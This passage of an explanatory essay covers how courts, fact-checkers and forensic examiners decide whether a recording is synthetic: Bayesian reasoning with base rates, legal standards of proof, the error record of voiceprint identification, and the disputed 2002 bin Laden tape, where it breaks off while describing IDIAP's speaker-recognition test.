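# Standards of Proof for Declaring a Recording Synthetic When Forensic Methods Disagree

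## What it means to prove a recording synthetic

Synthetic media are audio, video or images that a generative AI model has made or altered in substance. Those that imitate a real person or event are usually called deepfakes. Voice cloning has made synthetic audio cheap and quick to produce, so anyone confronted with a damaging recording can claim it is synthetic, and sometimes the claim is true. Fact-checkers, courts, intelligence analysts and forensic laboratories must then decide what they may say about the recording. Each has its own standard of proof, which is how strongly the evidence must favour a claim before they may assert it.

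On 3 December 2026, a 23-second clip of a voice like that of Karen Bass, the mayor of Los Angeles, making harmful remarks about immigrants surfaced on a social media page about local crime, according to MyNewsLA's *Bass Blasts ‘AI-Generated’ Audio Clip of Her Circulating Online* (2026). Bass said the next day, "The audio clip circulating online is fake. It is AI-generated." Newsroom America's *Mayor Bass Says Circulating Audio Clip Impersonating Her Voice Is AI-Generated Fake* (2026), which carried her statement, mentions no test of the file. If an editor asked a forensic voice examiner to test it, the answer could depend on the examiner. In *Same Speaker, Not Human*, Malinka, Firc and colleagues (2026) had two practising examiners judge the same Czech recordings by ear, and the two erred in opposite directions. Examiner A recognised all 16 sentences from the genuine recordings as human but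 identified only 4 of the 16 sentences in recordings generated entirely by ElevenLabs, a commercial voice-cloning service, as synthetic. Examiner B identified all 16 of those synthetic sentences but also called 11 of the 16 genuine sentences synthetic. Neither examiner made an error with high certainty, but a newsroom on deadline might not report how certain the examiner was.

### Three questions about one recording

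Experts can also seem to disagree because they have answered different questions. Examiners use speaker comparison to assess whether the voice on a recording is that of a named person. They use tamper examination to assess whether someone cut, joined, re-encoded or otherwise changed the file after it was made. They use synthesis detection to assess whether a machine or a human vocal tract produced the speech. A "yes" to any one of these questions does not answer the other two.

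A voice match cannot by itself rule out synthesis, because a good clone is made to match. In a further part of the Czech experiment, Examiner A compared each questioned recording with a genuine sample of the same speaker, using the software of everyday casework. The software returns a likelihood ratio, which here is how many times more probable the evidence is if the same person spoke in both recordings than if two different people did. The four genuine recordings scored between 3.1 and 388. Two of the four full ElevenLabs clones scored 32.7 and 14.9, well inside that range. The examiner's conclusions on those two did not raise the possibility of synthesis, even though the examiner knew that the set contained synthetic speech and had instructions to consider it. The experiment shows that this can happen, but Malinka and colleagues acknowledge that one examiner and four speakers cannot show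 how often it happens in real cases. The reason it can happen, according to *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026), is that a comparison may establish that two recordings share properties of a speaker without establishing how those properties got into the questioned one.

A match does not rule out editing either. Someone can splice a person's real sentences into a new order, and every sentence will still match.

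Evidence of editing does not prove that a recording is synthetic. Messaging apps re-encode audio, broadcasters trim it, and a leaker may cut out his own voice to protect himself, but none of this makes the speech artificial or changes who is speaking. An unedited file can still be synthetic, because a generator can produce a whole clip with no cuts. Partial fakes, in which one synthetic sentence sits among genuine ones, are harder to classify. All four ElevenLabs recordings of this type scored between 6.6 and 85.7 for "same speaker", and Examiner A raised possible synthesis in only one. The software scores the recording as a whole, so three real sentences can mask the fourth. An accurate report on such a file would say that the voice is mostly the purported speaker's, that someone altered the recording, and that a machine generated one sentence, since neither "fake" nor "genuine" summarizes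 it well.

Finally, proving that a machine made the speech does not identify the person it imitates or the person who ordered it. A candidate could use a clone of his own voice to read out a speech he wrote. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that, for images and video, a positive detector result gives little information about source or intent, and a negative result does not rule out a generator the detector was not trained on.

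Even three reassuring answers would not show that what is said in the recording is true. In October 2026 a 47-second phone call circulated in which a woman at an Ohio mental health centre appears to say that James Talarico, a candidate for the US Senate in Texas, had just left its care. Lead Stories' *What We Know About A Claim* (2026) reported the centre's statement that it had never treated him. Even if such a call were genuine, the woman's answer could still be wrong.

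### From a flag to a probability

A synthesis detector can go wrong in two ways. It gives a false positive when it calls a genuine recording synthetic, and a false negative when it calls a synthetic recording genuine. How much to believe a positive result depends on the rates of both errors and also on the base rate, the share of synthetic items among recordings of the kind under examination, before anyone tests this one. Bayes' rule combines them. In its odds form, with S for synthetic, G for genuine and E for the evidence, it reads:

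$$\frac{P(S \mid E)}{P(G \mid E)} = \frac{P(S)}{P(G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid S)}{P(E \mid G)}$$

In words, posterior odds equal prior odds times the likelihood ratio. The base rate supplies the prior odds, and the test supplies the ratio.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. A flag is nine times more probable if the clip is synthetic than if it is genuine, so the likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1 = 9. If 100 of 1,000 clips are synthetic, the detector flags 90 of those and 90 of the 900 genuine ones. Half of the 180 flagged clips are genuine, so a flagged clip is synthetic with probability 50%. Multiplying the prior odds by the likelihood ratio gives the same result, 1/9 × 9 = 1, or even odds. If half the clips are synthetic instead, a flag from the same detector gives odds of 1 × 9 = 9 to 1, or a probability of 90%.

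| Base rate | Probability that a flagged clip is synthetic | Probability that an unflagged clip is synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

Even a much better detector has this problem. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* gives the example of one that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine items. If 1% of all items are synthetic, about 48% of the items it flags are synthetic.

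Examiners have no agreed base rate for a leaked clip whose speaker denies it. *The DeepFake Detection Challenge (DFDC) Dataset* (2020) suggested that there may be less than one deepfake per million real videos, in which case anyone scanning a whole platform would get far more false alarms than true ones. *Deepfake Detection* (2022), a survey, soundly objects that this is the wrong population for a disputed item, because most real videos are undisputed. Hany Farid, a specialist in digital forensics, estimates in CBS News' *Detecting deepfakes, in a world where even reality is suspect* that half of widely viewed online content is fake, but that figure does not measure leaked audio either. Without an agreed rate, the safest practice is to repeat the calculation with several base rates and see whether the conclusion holds.

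A speaker's denial is weaker evidence that a recording is synthetic than it may seem. Someone who has been impersonated will almost certainly deny making the recording, but someone caught out by a genuine recording also has good reason to deny it, and benefits whenever the public believes the denial, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. If the two groups deny about equally often, the likelihood ratio of a denial is close to 1, so the denial barely changes the odds that the recording is synthetic.

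People commonly make two mistakes when they turn test results into probabilities. The first, which lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy, is to conclude that a flagged clip is 90% certain to be fake because the detector wrongly flags 10% of genuine clips. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), a suspect's blood matches a stain, and 5% of unrelated people would match by chance. If the suspect had a 1% chance of being the source before the test, the match raises it to about 17%, not 95%. The second mistake is to read a detector's score of 90% as a 90% probability that the recording is synthetic. That reading is correct only if the detector is calibrated on recordings like the one in dispute, so that about 90% of those it scores at 90% turn out to be synthetic. Malinka and colleagues would have examiners report a recording's origin as inconclusive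 when they cannot validate the detector for the recording's language, channel, compression and so on.

The other mistake is to multiply results that are not independent. If two detectors like the one above err independently and both flag a clip, their ratios multiply to 81, and a 10% base rate becomes 90%. If they disagree, their ratios of 9 and 1/9 cancel, and the probability returns to the base rate. But if the second detector merely repeats the first one's errors, perhaps because both learned from the same data, its flag adds nothing and the probability stays at the 50% reached after the first flag. At the trial of Janet and Malcolm Collins for a 1964 robbery in Los Angeles, for example, a mathematician multiplied the frequencies of traits such as a beard and a moustache to reach odds of 1 in 12 million, and the jury convicted. The Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction in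 1968, pointing out that such traits may go together.

Accuracy figures can also mislead. The image-detector test in *VendorBench-100* (2026) uses a collection that is 79% fake by design, so a program that answered "fake" every time would be right 79% of the time. Its likelihood ratio would be exactly 1, meaning its answer would be no evidence that an image is fake.

### How sure is sure enough

A probability does not settle what to say. That depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the probability that a recording is synthetic, C_fp the cost of calling a genuine recording synthetic, and C_fn the cost of failing to call out a fake. Asserting "synthetic" carries an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_fp, and holding back carries p × C_fn. Asserting is the cheaper course when the first is smaller than the second, which rearranges to:

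$$p > \frac{C_{fp}}{C_{fp} + C_{fn}}$$

If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, it is 0.9. With a base rate of 10%, the flagged clip in the example falls far short of 0.9, and reaching that threshold would require evidence with a likelihood ratio above 81. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow (2013) shows in *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* that many legal rules can be restated as tests of whether the strength of the evidence exceeds a set threshold.

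Falling short of the threshold for "synthetic" does not show that a recording is genuine. Calling it genuine is a separate claim, which can also do harm if it is wrong. A fact-checker who thinks that vouching for a fake is nine times worse than saying nothing about a genuine recording should vouch only when the probability that the recording is synthetic is below 0.1. Between 0.1 and 0.9 the result is inconclusive, because the evidence does not favour either hypothesis enough to report one.

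The harms of the two possible errors are hard to weigh. Wrongly declaring a recording synthetic excuses the speaker and brands the leaker a forger, while failing to declare a fake synthetic leaves an innocent person answering for words he never said. Which error is worse may change between the eve of an election and the year after. A threshold based on these harms changes with the circumstances, but legal standards mostly stay fixed. Ross observes in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that the same standard decides guilt for war crimes and for petty theft.

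A deeper objection is that a high probability is sometimes not proof at all. In a well-known hypothetical, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman, who cannot tell which company's bus it was, in a town where one company owns 80% of the buses. Most people think she should not win against that company on the percentage alone, although 80% is more than a civil case usually needs. The audio equivalent would be declaring a clip fake without listening to it because nine in ten clips from the same account turned out to be fake. Some legal theorists regard this reluctance to rely on statistics alone as a bias, given how often eyewitnesses are wrong. Others reply that a verdict also needs reasonably complete evidence, including whatever a conscientious investigation would have found. The second view is more convincing for recordings because the missing evidence often exists, such as an original file,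 a phone or the person who pressed record. This evidence helps establish a recording's provenance, the record of where the file came from, who held it and how it changed.

### The legal standards

Courts express their standards of proof in words, and scholars have attached rough numbers to most of them. The four that matter for recordings in American courts follow, from weakest to strongest.

| Standard | What it requires | Rough probability |
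|---|---|---|
| Evidence sufficient to support a finding | A reasonable jury could find the fact, whether or not the judge would | No settled figure; less than preponderance |
| Preponderance of the evidence | The fact is more likely than not; the usual civil standard | Over 0.5 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | An intermediate level for weighty civil matters, such as committing someone to hospital against their will | About 0.75 to 0.8 |
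| Beyond a reasonable doubt | The level for a criminal conviction | Often over 0.95; 0.9 on the nine-to-one costs above |

The weakest standard is the ordinary test for letting a jury hear a recording. Judges rarely attach numbers to these standards. They have paraphrased reasonable doubt as the absence of "moral certainty", and one federal appeals court held in 1988 that attempts to define it only "muddy the water".

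The same evidence can satisfy one standard of proof and fail another. A criminal jury acquitted O. J. Simpson of murder in 1995, and he then lost a civil suit over the killings. The outcome also depends on who has the burden of proof. If the flagged clip is equally likely to be synthetic or genuine, a party who must prove it synthetic by a preponderance of the evidence loses, and so does a party who must prove it genuine.

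Outside the courtroom, standards of proof take other forms. Fact-checkers choose a rating based on what they could confirm, or withhold one, as Lead Stories did when it filed the Talarico call under "What We Know". Intelligence analysts use a word such as "likely" to express a judgement and state separately how confident they are in its basis. Forensic examiners report how strongly their findings support one hypothesis over another, and leave the base rate and the verdict to the court.

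## Voiceprints and the error record of audio forensics

From the 1960s to the 1990s, forensic examiners in the United States compared charts of voices, known as voiceprints, and told juries whether the voice on a recording was the defendant's. Researchers spent decades testing this form of speaker comparison, which predates voice cloning, and reported error rates from under 1% to over 50%. Much of that spread comes from differences in the quality of the speech and in whether examiners could decline to answer. Both factors also affect accuracy figures for software that detects synthetic speech.

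### How examiners read a spectrogram

A voiceprint is a spectrogram, a picture of sound in which time runs from left to right, frequency runs from bottom to top, and darker marks mean more energy. Michigan State Police's *Voice Identification Research* describes the machine that drew voiceprints by playing a short sample of speech over and over. On each pass, a filter let through a narrow band of frequencies, slightly higher than the last, and a stylus drew a line of varying darkness on paper wrapped around a drum. In *Selected Topics in Forensic Voice Identification* (1993), a review he wrote at the FBI, Bruce Koenig explains that the mostly horizontal dark bands are formants, the resonances of the vocal tract, and the fine vertical lines are vibrations of the vocal cords.

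To compare two voices, an examiner had the suspect repeat the words on the questioned recording, if possible over the same kind of telephone line, and laid the two charts of each word side by side. He compared the frequency, width and slope of the formants and the length of each sound. He also listened for accent, breathing and habits of speech. Popular Science's *Graphing the Voice of Terror* describes a tape spliced by Tom Owen, a private examiner in New Jersey. It switched between a known voice and a questioned one every 2.5 seconds, so that he could hear each while he still remembered the other.

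Voiceprint identification assumes that one person's speech varies less between utterances than it differs from other people's. This assumption is less safe than the word "voiceprint" suggests, because nobody says a word in exactly the same way twice, whereas fingerprints do not change. George Doddington, a speaker-recognition researcher, called speech "a performance" in *Voice Authentication Trips Up the Experts* (2003).

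### Kersta's claim and Tosi's tests

Lawrence Kersta, an engineer at Bell Telephone Laboratories, announced in 1962 that trained people could match voiceprints with over 99% accuracy. His examiners were high-school girls with a week of training. They sorted voiceprint cards of one word, spoken four times by each of 5, 9 or 12 people, into one pile per speaker. They knew how many speakers there were, and every card belonged in one of the piles. *Voiceprints, like fingerprints, may be unique and almost unchangeable* (1962), a notice published that July, reported a lower accuracy for similar card-sorting, more than 97% over about 25,000 decisions.

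Kersta later testified in court, trained police officers and sold the machine. Other researchers who tried to reproduce his results got much higher error rates. Oscar Tosi, a speech scientist at Michigan State University, analysed trials in which nine of Kersta's trainees had to find one speaker among 50. About 6% of their answers were wrong, and individual error rates ranged from 0 to 14%.

Tosi then ran a much larger experiment for the state police, published in 1972. His team recorded 250 male students chosen to sound alike, without accents or speech defects. They trained 29 examiners for a month and gave them 34,992 trials. In each trial the examiners compared an unknown speaker's spectrograms of six or nine words with those of 10, 20 or 40 known speakers. The examiners worked by eye alone, spent about 15 minutes on a trial and had to give an answer. In "closed" trials the unknown speaker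 was always among the known ones, as in Kersta's test. In "open" trials he might not be, as when a detective has a few suspects.

| Task | Wrong person named | Speaker present but missed | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed, recordings from the same session, words spoken in isolation | 0.5% | Not possible | 0.5% |
| Open, recordings a month apart, words in the same sentences | About 5% | About 10% | About 15% |
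| Open, recordings a month apart, words in different sentences | 6.4% | 11.8% | 18.3% |

Kersta's result therefore held up, but only for a task detectives don't face. The rates for the last task also look better than they should, because each is a share of all trials and the true speaker was present in only half of them. When he was present, the examiners missed him 23.7% of the time and named someone else 5.4% of the time. When he was absent, the same figures imply that they named someone in about 7.5% of trials.

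Most people who cited Tosi's study quoted even lower error rates. In *United States v. Angleton* (2003), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas reviewed three decades of this research before excluding a voiceprint expert. By its account, Tosi reported 6% false identifications and 13% false eliminations, and said these rates fell to 2% and 5% if he left out answers the examiners had marked as uncertain. The lower rates follow from the finding that about 60% of the wrong answers were uncertain. But examiners who may decline to answer will also decline some trials they would have got right. If 100 trials produce 19 wrong answers and 81 right ones, removing the uncertain errors leaves about 7.6 wrong answers. If the examiners were also unsure of a fifth of their right answers, about 65 of those remain, and the error rate among the answers given is 10.5%, not 7.6%.

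Tosi's supporters replied that professionals would do better than students, because they also listen to the voices, take as long as they need and can ask for more speech. That is plausible, but the experiment did not test it. Critics pointed out that it also left out difficulties such as strong emotion and disguise. Barry Hazen's 1973 study suggests how much such conditions can matter. His examiners erred about 12% of the time when the known and unknown speakers said a word in the same context, and 52% to 57% of the time when the context differed.

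### What happens when examiners may decline

Working examiners often declined to reach a conclusion. Ernest Nash, who ran the voice identification unit of the Michigan State Police, made about 180 identifications and 450 eliminations in some 1,250 comparisons and left around 620 undecided, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia in *United States v. Raymond* (1972).

FBI examiners were stricter, giving a decision in only 35% of the 2,000 voice comparisons in a survey Koenig published in 1986. The error rates among those decisions were 0.31% for false identifications and 0.53% for false eliminations. These percentages fit one error in about 320 identifications and two in about 380 eliminations, so the record appears to rest on three known errors in about 700 decisions. If the examiners had been required to decide every comparison, the error rate would have depended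 on how they did on the other 1,300.

| Treatment of the 1,300 undecided comparisons | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 3 of 700 | 0.4% |
| Force an answer, with 18% wrong as in Tosi's hardest task | 237 of 2,000 | 12% |
| Force an answer, with half wrong as in guessing | 653 of 2,000 | 33% |

The FBI examiners were right to decline when a tape was poor, since a forced guess could have put an innocent person under suspicion. But their error rate of under 1% covered only the one-third of recordings they considered good enough, and it was a mistake to quote it for voiceprints in general. Hirotaka Nakasone, an FBI scientist, testified in *Angleton* that examiners differed over which tapes were good enough, so another laboratory using the same method could have a different error rate.

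The count of three errors is also doubtful. In casework, unlike in experiments, an examiner learns of an error only if somebody finds out who spoke and tells him. The Michigan State Police unit had examined 673 voices in 291 cases by the end of Tosi's project. It identified 105 people, eliminated 172 and reached no opinion on 396. In thirty cases a person it had identified later confessed or made admissions, and the unit learned of no wrong identification. But it could not always get information from the investigators, so for most of the 105 it had no confirmation either way. A confession is also imperfect confirmation, since a suspect may confess because the police tell him his voice matched.

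If investigators discover and report only one error in ten, the single false identification in the FBI survey would represent about ten, and the true rate would be about 3% instead of 0.31%. False eliminations are probably even harder to discover, because the police stop investigating the person. Scientific American's *Voice Analysis Should Be Used with Caution in Court* reports that no country keeps a register of voice investigations, so no outside record can supply the missing errors.

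Examiners' reports sometimes reveal an error by contradicting each other. Koenig notes that in a threat case decided by the Los Angeles Board of Civil Service Commissioners in 1992, three certified examiners identified the suspect with high confidence and two others eliminated him. Whoever made the threat, at least two certified examiners were wrong.

In 1976 the FBI requested a study from the National Academy of Sciences, whose research council appointed eight experts in acoustics, speech, engineering and law. Koenig summarised their 1979 report for the FBI's bulletin. The committee found that accuracy varied widely with the voices, the recording conditions, the equipment, the examiner's skill and what the examiner knew about the case. Researchers had measured error rates for only a few combinations of these factors. For most forensic work, "objectively justified error rates are virtually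 impossible to determine." The committee considered whether an error rate is low enough for a particular case to be a question of values, which science cannot settle. It took no position on whether courts should admit voiceprints, but said that anyone presenting them should explain their limits. The FBI used them only to guide investigations and refused to testify about them.

### Twenty matching words

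Private examiners continued to testify and reported their conclusions on a fixed scale. The American Board of Recorded Evidence, a certifying body that some of them had formed after a dispute over standards, used a seven-level scale. The examiner counted the words that were clear enough to compare in both recordings, then counted how many looked and sounded very similar or very dissimilar.

| Conclusion | Share of comparable words that must agree (or differ) | Minimum number of such words | Usable formants in each word |
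|---|---|---|---|
| Identification (or elimination) | 90% | 20 | 3 |
| Probable identification (or elimination) | 80% | 15 | 2 |
| Possible identification (or elimination) | 80% | 10 | 2 |
| Inconclusive | Below both "possible" levels, or the examiner believes no meaningful decision is obtainable | None | None |

The scale was useful because it stopped examiners who followed it from declaring a match on a few words, and it defined "inconclusive". Owen still pronounced the voice on the 2002 bin Laden tape genuine, although it shared only about six words with the known sample.

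Readers can easily mistake the percentages for probabilities. "Probable identification" means that 80% of the comparable words looked and sounded very similar, not that the suspect is 80% likely to be the speaker. The scale also does not account for how many other people would match equally well. Fifteen similar words are strong evidence only if few men with the suspect's accent would produce them, but the scale gives the same conclusion even if most would.

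Small differences in the evidence can also change the level an examiner reports. Stephen Cain, the expert in *Angleton*, reported a "possible elimination" in 1998, with at least ten words that did not match. In April 2003 he filtered the tape again, counted at least fifteen and changed his conclusion to "probable elimination", but at the hearing he testified to "possible elimination". He had listed only the words that differed, so nobody could check whether they made up 80% of the total.

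### Likelihood ratios and Cllr

The modern alternative is the likelihood ratio, which the software in the Czech experiment reported. The top of the ratio measures how similar the two voices are, allowing for how much one person's speech varies. The bottom measures how typical the shared features are among other people who might have been speaking. For example, both recordings might have a whistled "s" that would turn up 90% of the time if the same man spoke in both. If 3% of men with his accent whistle their "s", the ratio is 0.9/0.03 = 30. If 60% do, the ratio is 1.5, and the match is almost no evidence that the same man spoke in both.

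The European Network of Forensic Science Institutes adopted this reasoning in its 2015 guideline for evaluative reporting. Examiners following it state at least two competing propositions and report how probable the findings are under each, but not how probable the propositions themselves are. They can also put the ratio of these probabilities into words, such as "moderate support" for a value between 10 and 100.

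Morrison and Thompson (2017), in *Assessing the Admissibility of a New Generation of Forensic Voice Comparison Testimony*, distinguish the likelihood ratio, which is a way of reasoning about evidence, from the approaches examiners use to extract information from speech. They list four approaches: listening, reading spectrograms, measuring acoustic features such as formants, and running automatic speaker-recognition software. Examiners can use a likelihood ratio with any of them, but doing so does not make the method accurate. The examiner still has to validate the method on many pairs of recordings whose speakers are known, under conditions like those of the case, including the language, telephone channel, noise and length of the speech.

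Examiners summarise the result with a measure called Cllr, the log-likelihood-ratio cost, which Niko Brümmer and Johan du Preez introduced in 2006:

$$C_{llr} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{1}{N_s}\sum_{i=1}^{N_s}\log_2\left(1+\frac{1}{LR_i}\right)+\frac{1}{N_d}\sum_{j=1}^{N_d}\log_2\left(1+LR_j\right)\right]$$

Here N_s is the number of same-speaker pairs, N_d is the number of different-speaker pairs, and LR is the likelihood ratio the method gives each pair. Each pair adds a penalty that grows the further its ratio points in the wrong direction. A same-speaker pair with a ratio of 100 has a penalty of only 0.014, but the same pair with a ratio of 1/100 has a penalty of 6.7. A perfect system scores close to 0. A system that always returns a ratio of 1, which gives the court no information, scores exactly 1.

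Cllr penalizes overconfidence, which an ordinary error rate does not measure. For example, three hypothetical systems might each point the wrong way in 5% of same-speaker pairs and 5% of different-speaker pairs. The first always returns a likelihood ratio of 19 or 1/19, which is what a 5% error rate justifies, and scores 0.29. The second always returns 1,000 or 1/1,000 and scores 0.50. The third always returns a million or a millionth and scores 1.00, no better than a system that provides no information.

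Cllr also removes the advantage of declining to decide. An undecided comparison counts as a likelihood ratio of 1, which carries a penalty of 1. If FBI examiners in the 1986 survey left same-speaker and different-speaker pairs undecided equally often, their Cllr would have been at least 0.65, even if every decision they made had been correct and certain.

Automatic systems have outperformed untrained listeners in recent validation. In an experiment reported by Criminal Legal News, listeners judged speakers of Australian English and did worse than an automatic system, even when they spoke Australian English themselves. Most did worse than a hypothetical system that provided no useful information, which can happen when a listener is confident and wrong. About half lowered their estimate of their own ability after the test, so many had not expected to do so poorly.

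Training in phonetics does not necessarily help people recognize voices. In a 1978 experiment by the phonetician Peter Ladefoged, seven people tried to identify their colleagues by voice, but one of the voices belonged to a man they did not know. Five mistook him for a colleague, and most of those five had doctorates in phonetics.

These results do not show how well an automatic system would do on a leaked call. According to Popular Science, the best commercial systems in about 2003 had error rates below 0.5% on clean samples but had trouble with noisy ones. A high ratio would not rule out a clone either, as the Czech experiment showed.

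### Error rates in court

American courts have used two tests for scientific evidence, which treat error rates very differently. Under *Frye v. United States*, a 1923 decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., a method must be generally accepted in its field, so error rates matter only insofar as they persuade scientists. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge must examine reliability directly, considering whether the method has been tested and peer reviewed, its known or potential error rate, the standards that control its use, and whether scientists generally accept it. Federal courts and many states now follow *Daubert*, while some states keep *Frye*.

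In *Raymond*, someone telephoned the Washington police with a false report of an officer in trouble, and a gunman shot the sergeant who responded. Nash identified the caller as Albert Raymond. The judge admitted the identification, mainly because of Tosi's study. He reasoned that Nash's error rate should be lower than the students', since Nash had more experience, more time and more speech and could decline to decide. Tosi called the possibility of a mistake by Nash "negligible". Ladefoged, who had earlier testified against voiceprints, now testified for them. But nobody had measured Nash's error rate, so the experiment could not show that it was lower than the students'. In 1974 the appeals court held that voiceprints had not won the general acceptance that *Frye* required, but let the convictions stand because of the other evidence.

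Other courts disagreed, and by one count that Morrison and Thompson cite, published rulings between 1967 and 1999 favoured admission by 22 to 15.

*Angleton* shows how *Daubert* changed the argument over voiceprints. Las Vegas police had seized a tape from Roger Angleton in 1997, and the defence wanted Cain to testify that the unknown speaker on it was unlikely to be Robert Angleton, the defendant. The government called Nakasone. In the 1980s he had told a court that voiceprints were reliable, citing the FBI's low error rates. He now testified that years of research had failed to support the method's basic assumption or to produce reliable error rates.

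The judge excluded Cain's testimony. She found that the error rate was unknown and varied with the conditions, and that the FBI's figure of under 1% had not been reliably repeated. She also found faults in Cain's own work. The questioned tape had an echo that the comparison sample lacked, the defendant had sounded monotonous when he repeated the phrases, and Cain's report contained no statement of accuracy. The ruling kept an unreliable expert from the jury, but it also deprived the accused of evidence.

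Morrison and Thompson found no reported case after *Angleton* in which spectrographic testimony survived a *Daubert* challenge. The FBI used the technique in investigations until 2011, then switched to automatic systems, which it also did not offer in court. In 2015, prosecutors in a New York terrorism case, *United States v. Ahmed*, offered testimony based partly on automatic speaker recognition. The judge held a long hearing, but a plea agreement ended the case before any ruling.

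Excluding the expert leaves jurors to compare the voices themselves. In a 2013 case in Puerto Rico, a federal judge thought jurors were "perfectly well-equipped" to do this. Morrison and Thompson disagree because lay listeners vary widely in ability and overestimate their own, and the Australian experiment supports them. A court that excludes an expert because the expert's error rate is unknown may be relying on jurors whose error rate is also unknown and probably high.

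### The 95% shot

An acoustic finding can also be given a high probability and still be wrong because nobody has checked one of its assumptions. In 1978 a US House of Representatives committee investigating the assassination of President Kennedy had a recording of Dallas police radio traffic from the day of the shooting, apparently made while a police motorcycle's microphone was stuck open. Listeners could hear no shots, but the recording contained bursts of sharp impulses. Acoustic scientists fired test shots in Dealey Plaza, where Kennedy was shot, recorded the echoes and compared them with the impulses. They put the chance that one group was a shot from the grassy knoll, ahead of the motorcade, at about 50%. Two other experts, Mark Weiss and Ernest Aschkenasy, calculated the expected echoes more precisely and raised it to 95% or more. Lee Harvey Oswald had fired from behind, so a shot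 from the knoll meant a second gunman. Largely on this evidence, the committee concluded in 1979 that Kennedy had probably died as the result of a conspiracy.

The experts had estimated that random noise would match the predicted echoes this well no more than 5% of the time. They then subtracted that figure from 100%, which is the prosecutor's fallacy. They also assumed that the impulses were recorded at the moment of the shooting, but in 1982 a National Academy of Sciences panel led by the physicist Norman Ramsey showed that they were not.

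The police had recorded their two radio channels separately. Steve Barber, a drummer in Ohio, was playing a copy of the first channel that came with a magazine when he heard a faint voice at the point of the supposed shots. The panel traced it to the county sheriff, who had said "hold everything secure" on the second channel about a minute after the assassination. An open microphone had evidently picked up his words from a nearby police radio, so the impulses came too late to be the shots that killed Kennedy. The panel confirmed the match by comparing spectrograms of the phrase from the two channels. This was far safer than a voiceprint because both recordings had captured the same utterance, so the panel did not have to allow for how a person's speech varies from one utterance to the next.

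## The 2002 bin Laden tape: intelligence analysts against a speaker-recognition system

On 12 November 2002 the Arabic television network Al Jazeera broadcast an audio recording of a man who sounded like Osama bin Laden, the leader of al-Qaeda. The United States had lacked firm evidence that bin Laden was alive for about a year. The speaker praised a series of recent attacks and threatened more. According to Associated Press' *U.S. intelligence authenticates bin Laden tape* (2002), the latest event he mentioned was the killing of an American diplomat in Jordan on 28 October, so he had recorded the message no more than about two weeks before the broadcast.

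Six days later American officials said the voice was "almost certainly" bin Laden's, according to a Reuters report in Dawn, *Tape has Osama's voice* (2002). On 28 November the French channel France 2 broadcast the opposite finding from the Dalle Molle Institute for Perceptual Artificial Intelligence (IDIAP), a Swiss laboratory that had run the tape through speaker-recognition software. RFE/RL (2002) reported that IDIAP was 95% certain the voice was not bin Laden's, while the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) were almost certain it was.

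### An impostor, not a machine

The dispute was over whether the speaker was bin Laden or a man imitating him. Few people suspected a synthetic voice. *Bin Laden Speaking*, an article in Speech Technology, explains that a natural-sounding one required at least ten hours of high-quality studio recordings, while a forger would have had only old tapes of uneven sound. Caroline Henton, a specialist in synthetic speech, told the magazine that a noisy channel could hide the joins in synthetic speech, but that she had heard no system able to reproduce the "hectoring and invective" of bin Laden's speeches. Dawn, in its account of the French broadcast, wrote that IDIAP's director, Hervé Bourlard, thought the voice might have been artificial. Other newspapers reported only that he suspected an impostor.

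Tampering was a more realistic worry, since someone could have inserted a few words about recent attacks into an old speech. An American intelligence official told Reuters there was no sign of this.

### What the American agencies disclosed

The same official said that experienced linguists and translators had examined the tape and that experts had made "highly sophisticated technical reviews" of it. The agencies did not publish a score, an error rate or a list of the comparison recordings.

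Officials' stated certainty rose during the week from "almost certain" to "almost 100 percent" sure, according to CNN's *Hunt for Bin Laden* (2002). When a reporter asked whether the government had concluded that the voice was bin Laden's, deputy press secretary Scott McClellan said yes, but added that experts could not say so with "100 percent certainty" (White House, *Press Briefing by Scott McClellan*, 2002). Listeners could learn little from that caveat about how confident the experts were, because it would be true at 60% and also at 99.9%.

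Some of the analysts' certainty probably came from outside the recording. CNN's correspondent said the officials he talked to had always thought bin Laden was probably alive, and American intelligence had already confirmed several tapes from earlier in 2002 as his. The references to recent attacks dated the tape, but they were weaker evidence of the speaker's identity than they seemed, because an impostor would have mentioned the same attacks.

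Someone convinced that bin Laden was dead could reject almost any voice match. A columnist declared him dead in May 2002. In January 2004 Al Jazeera broadcast another tape, whose speaker mentioned the capture of Saddam Hussein, and a CIA official called the voice "likely" to be bin Laden's. In MIT Technology Review's *The Voice of Osama bin Laden*, the columnist replied that he still thought bin Laden was dead. If he allowed a 1% chance that bin Laden had made the tape, a voice match 19 times more probable if bin Laden had made it than if he had not would have raised that chance to only 16%. The columnist was wrong, since American forces killed bin Laden in Pakistan in 2011. The 2002 tape is therefore more likely to be genuine than it seemed to him, though an impersonator could still have made it while bin Laden was alive.

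The government could react to the threat before identifying the voice. The day after the broadcast, President Bush said he would leave the identification to the experts but that the message was serious (Garamone, 2002, *Osama or Not, U.S. to Take Threat Seriously, Prez Says*). The broadcast helped prompt terror alerts that week, before the analysts had finished. An unnecessary alert does much less harm than an ignored warning, so a modest probability that the voice was bin Laden's was enough to justify one, though telling the public that he was the speaker required a higher probability.

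### How IDIAP tested the tape

France 2 supplied about two hours of recordings of bin Laden, his associates and other Arabic speakers. Popular Science describes what the researchers did with them:

1. They used 15 authenticated recordings of bin Laden to build a statistical model of his voice.
2. They tested the model on 15 other authenticated recordings and on 16 recordings of other people. Two of the 16 were of a person deliberately imitating passages from the real tapes. The sound quality of the whole set ranged from good to poor.
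3. They plotted each result as a point on a graph with a dividing line. Points on one side counted as bin Laden and points on the other as someone else, and the further a point lay from the line, the more certain the result.
4. They ran the Al Jazeera tape through the same program.

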